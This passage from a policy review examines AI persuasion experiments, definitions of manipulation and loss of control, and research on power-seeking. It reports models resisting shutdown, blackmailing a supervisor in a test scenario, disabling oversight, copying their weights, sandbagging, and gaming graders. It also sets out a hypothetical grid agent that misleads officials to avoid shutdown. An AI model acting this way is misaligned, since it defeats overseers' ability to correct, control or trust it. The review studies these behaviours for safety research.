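| Britain's AI Security Institute | A research domain called human influence | No intent, deception or scale; persuasion is included |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | A risk area with its own warning lines | Success at persuading people |
| World Internet Conference report and UN panel | Mainly a threat to information | No numerical threshold |

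### Where persuasion ends

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

Google DeepMind's researchers use a different test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Suppose a companion app sends a lonely user pleading messages to stop them logging off. The user may understand the tactic and still give in. This would count as manipulation under a test based on reasoning, but might not under one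 based on awareness. EU law is closer to the reasoning test, because the European Commission's *Recital 29* includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. They consider an attempt to manipulate someone wrong even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's right to think a decision through. The ban in Article 5, by contrast, depends on outcomes.

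To measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how well it succeeds in influencing people, researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A company that only counts manipulative passages in transcripts will therefore learn little about how many people changed their minds.

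Even this study can't fully separate manipulation from persuasion, because someone who changes their mind may have responded to a trick, a good argument or both. The researchers therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also puts manipulating, persuading and deceiving in a single item in its list of capabilities. Most of the other experiments measure persuasion too, so they show how much AI can influence people but not whether it does so illegitimately.

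### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

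Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or what looked like facts. Models instructed to supply information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which is surprising given how much public worry concerns personalised targeting. Conversation mattered more than personalisation, with two OpenAI models 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

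Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training after the initial stage could matter more. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also built a system that chose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. The small model's initial training took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-thirteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A law that applies only to the largest models could therefore miss a smaller model that is highly persuasive.

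Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Of 466,769 claims, 81% were more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. The models didn't seem to persuade by lying, because telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

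### AI against debaters and canvassers

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with people who had strong reasons to win. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals.

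| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, though this could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

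Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, although giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

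Both contests took place in typed conversation between strangers, which suits a language model. A canvasser on a doorstep or a trusted friend might do better.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise naturally. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

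One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a broader measure, the average of three questions on a five-point scale, the covert chatbot moved people by 0.05 points, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation moved them by 0.49 points.

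The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of users never encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was about 0.09 points on the same scale, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention in a conversation about household budgets is a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

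The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.49 to about 0.2, which is still four times the covert effect.

### What the contrast means for official definitions

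The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code both emphasise influence that people don't notice. The basic income experiment suggests that this kind of influence can be much weaker than open argument. A definition of manipulation that strictly required secrecy would exclude the technique that moved opinion most in that experiment.

The result doesn't show that covert influence is always weak. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. In standardised terms, this shifted opinion nearly half as much as the open conversation about basic income did. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with biased AI suggestions. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. In both cases people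 were already discussing or writing about the subject, so the AI didn't need a chance to raise it.

"Covert" can also mean either hiding a purpose, as the chatbot in the basic income experiment did, or hiding an identity, as a fake account posing as a neighbour does. Such an account can still argue openly and at length, which makes it more like the debate experiments than the chatbot's eight weeks of passing mentions. The 1-point result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of networks of fake accounts.

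Campaigns, charities and public health agencies depend on effective persuasion, which is a good reason not to classify all of it as manipulation. Accuracy may be a better test of manipulation than secrecy. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Someone can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still not know which of its 37 claims are false. Regulators can check claims against evidence, at least on factual questions, but they would still have to judge arguments that mislead by leaving things out.

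Covert instructions also leave traces that regulators could look for. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political.

### Influence operations and their reach

Outside experiments, governments and political groups have used AI to try to change people's opinions. Bengio and colleagues consider it likely or very likely that AI helped keep the level of influence operations high, since several sources describe groups using it to produce more material. Much less is known about the material's effects. AI companies that investigated such operations found little evidence that people shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

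The 1% figure leaves out anything that nobody flagged or recognised as AI-generated, and it counts items rather than the people who saw them. AI companies, which supply much of this evidence, also can't track everything that happens to a text after it leaves their systems.

Writing quality probably does not limit these propaganda operations. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21 points, compared with 23 for articles from real covert campaigns. Getting people to read propaganda often costs more than producing it, and AI mainly reduces the cost of production.

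That could change as operations move from posting to conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. This matters because conversation was far more persuasive than a written message in the 2025 experiments. But a report that an operation held such conversations doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

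Companies that control popular chatbots already have an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed that a chatbot can push a political claim on users who had not asked about it, and that people easily notice when it does so clumsily.

### From a survey answer to a catastrophe

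Persuasion can steal an election or cause a lasting loss of trust only if the changed opinions last until people act on them. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A conversation the night before a vote is therefore more worrying than one months earlier, unless people have such conversations repeatedly, which these experiments didn't test.

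In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

A weak effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. In a hypothetical referendum with 30 million voters, suppose 1.5 million have one openly persuasive conversation months before the vote. A 21-point shift would change 315,000 answers, but if only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the 2026 follow-up, about 44,000 votes would change. If 15 million voters used a chatbot with secret instructions, a 1-point shift would change 150,000 votes. The covert campaign could have the larger total effect because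 it reaches ten times as many people, although the 1-point estimate comes from an issue on which opinions should be easy to move.

**Counter-persuasion.** In the experiments, nobody countered the chatbot's arguments, but in a real campaign voters also hear from the other side, journalists, friends and perhaps a rival's chatbot. If both sides reach the same people with equally persuasive systems, much of the effect may cancel out. That protection fails where one company or government controls the chatbot that most people use. Bengio and colleagues find that labelling content as AI-generated hasn't reduced its persuasive effect.

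An operation aimed at a minister, a general or a central banker doesn't need a mass audience, and an official who uses an AI assistant every day will bring up the important subjects themselves. None of the experiments tested officials making high-stakes decisions. In the closest study, 108 people worked with 40,000-word documents in realistic scenarios, and an AI system that tried to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour. The study is small, and officials have colleagues who might catch an error. But it suggests that covert influence may be most effective when people depend on AI for facts they have no time to check.

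The evidence supports concern about close elections and about officials who rely heavily on AI. It doesn't show that AI can control a population's beliefs, and no documented influence operation has come close to meeting any official definition of a catastrophe.

### An agent that persuades officials not to switch it off

Suppose an AI agent schedules electricity for a national grid. After an audit finds that it has ignored some instructions, two energy officials have to decide whether to switch it off. Without being asked, the agent sends them a briefing that predicts blackouts if it is switched off. The briefing leaves out the agent's own finding that the old software could do the job. The officials let the agent keep running. The off switch still works, and no harm has occurred.

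| Document | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably both | The officials probably count as high-stakes decision-makers, and people may have lost the ability to shut the agent down reliably |
| AI Security Institute's research agenda | Manipulation | Human influence includes deception; the domain for autonomous systems would need harmful action |
| UN panel | Arguably loss of control | People can't reliably stop an agent that can talk them out of it; the panel's findings on manipulation concern voters and companion chatbots |
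| British Cabinet Office description | Arguably loss of control | The agent may have evaded oversight by hiding a fact from its overseers |
| International AI Safety Report | Neither | Nobody used the agent maliciously, and regaining control would be cheap |
| Gladstone's plan | Neither yet | Nobody used it as a weapon, and it hasn't escaped all efforts at containment, though its behaviour fits the plan's account of power-seeking |
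| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Neither, unless mass casualties or $1 billion in damage were foreseeable | Manipulation isn't covered, and evading control counts only with harm on that scale |

The main disagreement is about whether people still control an AI system if they could switch it off but it has misled them into leaving it on. One view is that they do, at least in a narrow sense, because they could use the switch at any time. The other is that they don't, because a switch protects people only if they know when to use it, and the system has interfered with that knowledge. The second view makes more sense when the system supplies most of the information about its own performance.

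Suppose instead that the briefing is complete and accurate, and blackouts really are likely. The EU Code would probably not treat this as manipulation, because the agent has distorted nothing. It would probably not treat it as loss of control either, because the officials made an informed choice. The AI Security Institute's human influence domain, which includes persuasion, would still cover it. An agent that argues for its own continued operation without being asked may deserve investigation even if its argument is correct.

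The officials can't tell the honest briefing from the misleading one by reading them, so they need a separate source of information, such as engineers who can test the old software. The debate experiments also suggest an easy precaution, which is to limit how much the agent can write and give the officials time to check each claim. In those experiments, doing this made the AI only as persuasive as skilled people, rather than more persuasive.

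The classification can also change without any new action by the agent. If the officials leave it running for five years after the misleading briefing and the grid operator dismantles the old software, switching the agent off could become extremely costly. The case could then meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control.

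## AI systems that seek power

Power-seeking rarely has a category of its own in official assessments. Gladstone's plan treats it as an example of loss of control, the EU Code lists it as a possible source of loss of control, and China's official framework classifies it as a defect in models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't mention it.

Power-seeking can also serve as a warning sign. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven signs for governments to watch for. Two of them, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, cover most of what power-seeking means.

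Power-seeking and loss of control can occur separately. If an agent gives itself extra server time to finish a task and staff take it back the next day, the agent has sought power but people have kept control. If a faulty trading program sells shares faster than anyone can stop it, people have lost control for a while, even though the program was not seeking power. A government that recorded only losses of control would miss the first case, which could be an early warning.

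### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be permanent, whether the system must have a goal of its own, and whether harm must follow. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a scale for comparing them. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and compared them by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to interrupt. The scale has three degrees:

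- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event in the US government's risk assessment
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent loss that ends in human extinction

| Document | Must the loss be permanent? | Must the AI have its own goal? | Must harm follow? | Degrees it covers |
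|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nearly: regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | No, a person could direct it | Not stated, but the report concentrates on severe cases | Bounded and Strict |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No, misalignment is one possible origin | Only through the AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Mostly Bounded and Strict |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Mostly Bounded and Strict |
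| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No, unintended goals are one item on a list | Not for most items on the list | All three |
| Gladstone's plan | In effect, because the system escapes all efforts to contain its impact | Yes, the plan attributes the loss to alignment failure | Implied | The worst Bounded cases and Strict |
| British Cabinet Office | No | Not stated | No | All three |
| World Internet Conference report | It must be hard to reverse | No | Potentially, on a very large scale | Bounded and Strict |
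| UN panel | No | Arguably, since a misaligned goal is one of its three conditions | No | All three |

Only Gladstone's definition clearly requires the system to have its own goal. Most of the others can also cover a system that a person directs or one that malfunctions, so evidence about power-seeking is relevant to only some of the ways people could lose control.

The Senate bill is the broadest. Its loss-of-control scenarios, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize them, include an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200.

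Apollo's scale has a gap near the top. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision but people survived, the outcome would be too permanent for the Bounded degree and not deadly enough for the Strict one. This kind of disempowerment is the main concern in the theoretical work on power-seeking.

### Why power would be useful

Gladstone argues that a capable system would protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Omohundro made a similar argument earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

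Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the concern into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
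4. Some of these systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six claims are true at about 5% in April 2021, calling that estimate "highly-unstable", and at more than 10% a year later. The estimate is unstable because it multiplies six probabilities, so a modest change to each can more than double the result. If each claim had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%.

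In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks arguments of this kind assume too quickly that an agent will do whatever is useful for its goals. He accepts that money would help with many goals, but points out that most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An AI system might likewise have goals that limit how far it would go for power. Thorstad expects some misalignment, but misalignment can be as minor as slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. The argument for catastrophe needs a system that cares so little about people that it would accept disempowering all of them.

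Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what a badly worded instruction leaves out. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, because a model can describe the right choice in conversation and make a different one when it has a task to finish.

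Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a million dollars gives someone more power than control of a local newspaper depends on what they want to achieve. The ranking is clearer when one option offers almost absolute power, which would help with nearly any goal. The theory is therefore more informative about this extreme case, which nobody can test, than about agents with limited options, such as today's.

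### Three times in four

The earlier example of a robot choosing between one room and three illustrated the mathematical paper that Gladstone cited, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Staying on is best three times in four if it allows a choice between three outcomes, shutdown leads to a fourth, and all four have random rewards.

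The proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 9 points, and the three outcomes of staying on, A, B and C, are worth 5, 3 and 1. Shutdown is the best choice, but if it swaps rewards with A, B or C, staying on becomes best. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 of every 100 arrangements of the rewards. The general theorem covers much more complicated environments, but it shows only that staying on is best for most arrangements, without giving an exact fraction.

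The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often only partly observable. Even under ideal conditions, in one of their examples, the option that gives the agent more power is the best choice only one time in three. They also don't yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

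The most criticized assumption is that all arrangements of the rewards count equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good ones. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) develops this objection against a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats every goal consistent with a system's training as equally likely. In Thorstad's example, people who have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes don't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, however, a system that had never encountered this situation in training would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake. Current language models apply what they have learned to new cases much better than this assumption implies.

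Most conceivable goals would favour resisting shutdown, but that is a weak reason to predict that a trained model will resist it. Researchers still have to test trained models to find out whether training produces the goals developers want.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

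The models may simply have been trying to finish their assigned work. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when a clearer instruction explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

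A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Telling the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them also worked. This should have made them resist more if they were protecting their own existence, so the result counts against reading the original experiment as evidence of a survival drive.

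Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was a single study, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study. But unclear instructions can't explain all of the resistance, since Grok 4 kept working in about two-thirds of runs after a fairly clear instruction. An operator in an emergency may not have time to find wording that works.

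Thorstad argues that an agent should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and may then prefer to stop. This would make shutdown easier than some theorems suggest, but only if the agent cares about what people want and believes they have a good reason for asking.

Researchers have also tried training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to lengthen the game. The agents learned to choose between short and long games more or less at random, and to collect as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a two-step game offers one coin and pressing the button adds three steps and a second coin, an ordinary agent presses it, while an indifferent agent does so only about half the time. The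 loss grows if the longer game contains more coins. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which the experiments haven't settled.

### Blackmail and lies in invented workplaces

Other experiments put models under pressure to do something harmful. In a 2025 test that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

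Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements when the researchers asked about it. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers.

Sceptics object that these scenarios are contrived. The blackmail test supplied a threat, a secret and a way to use it, and telling a model to achieve its goal at all costs might reasonably imply that the usual limits don't apply. Defenders can reply that researchers have to create rare conditions to learn about a dangerous failure before it happens in a system with real access. That reply justifies using the tests to show that a model can behave this way, but not to estimate how often models would blackmail people in real offices.

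### Models that recognise a test

A model may also realise that the situation is invented. In one test of o3 quoted by Bengio and colleagues, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility of doing badly on purpose so that its developers would release it. In some other experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence from newer models, with a particular focus on the "grader", the process that scores a model's output. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview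 gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Test awareness makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. A model that recognises the blackmail scenario as fiction may choose blackmail because the story seems to call for it, and the test would then overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if a model behaves well because it expects to be checked but behaves worse when unchecked.

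### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves just like one that does what its developers want, because graders mostly reward what developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the model believe that the grader and the developers disagreed.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on large numbers of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. For the other, the documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because a model might have treated them as false or as signs of a test.

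One experiment used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
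|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader wanted the task finished, so that information didn't make it less honest. It became much more honest after learning that the grader wanted honesty.

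The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents instead described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

Two other models had learned to cheat on coding tests while Redwood Research was training them. One, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

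To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It usually could, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model's training was too weak, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The study also covers only one o3 training run and mostly short coding tasks. Because the versions studied had no safety training, the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

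Seeking reward is also different from seeking power. None of these tests measured whether a model would gather resources or avoid shutdown, and a model that sought only a good score might be quite easy to control. Højmark and colleagues suggest two ways that reward-seeking could lead to power-seeking, though the experiments found neither. A model might try to take over the process that gives it rewards, or it might satisfy its graders to avoid modification while it pursued some other goal.

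The results bear on the argument about random goals, because the late version of o3 had learned a tendency that was neither random nor what its developers intended. They also weaken Thorstad's reassurance that language models understand morality. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

### How far the 2026 incidents answer the sceptics

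The Hugging Face breach weakens the objection that models misbehave only in contrived scenarios, because nobody had written a scenario that invited the agents to attack another company. The agents that gathered credentials for the group also fit the definition of power-seeking. But the unsolvable test problems had put the agents under unusual pressure, so the breach is weak evidence of how agents behave during ordinary work.

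Another objection is that people read human ambition into machines, and Tucker and colleagues made a similar one to the UN panel's wording. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to this objection, and their theorem depends on how many options an agent has, not on any instinct for power. Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing what a model does under two beliefs instead of trusting its account of its reasons. The objection still applies to some terms, such as "scheming", the first of the seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list. The word implies a hidden plan, which is much harder to establish than the theft of a password.

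The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, see AI as a normal technology. They expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. The breach partly supports this view, because better isolation would probably have prevented it. But these methods can't keep AI under control if a leading developer doesn't apply them in time, as OpenAI's late alarm showed.

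The incidents do not test the central claim about power-seeking. No agent is known to have withstood a determined attempt to shut it down or to have sought power for its own sake, and the damage was far less than the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth claim. The Hugging Face breach was a Deviation, the lowest degree on Apollo Research's scale.

The breach looks more serious on the 0-to-5 scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. Their criteria for level 4 include strategic concealment, measurable harm and three or more warning signs in a single case. The breach arguably met all of these, but level 4 also mentions widespread incidents in deployed systems, and this one happened during an internal test. The ratings differ because Apollo grades the damage done, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count signs that something worse could follow.
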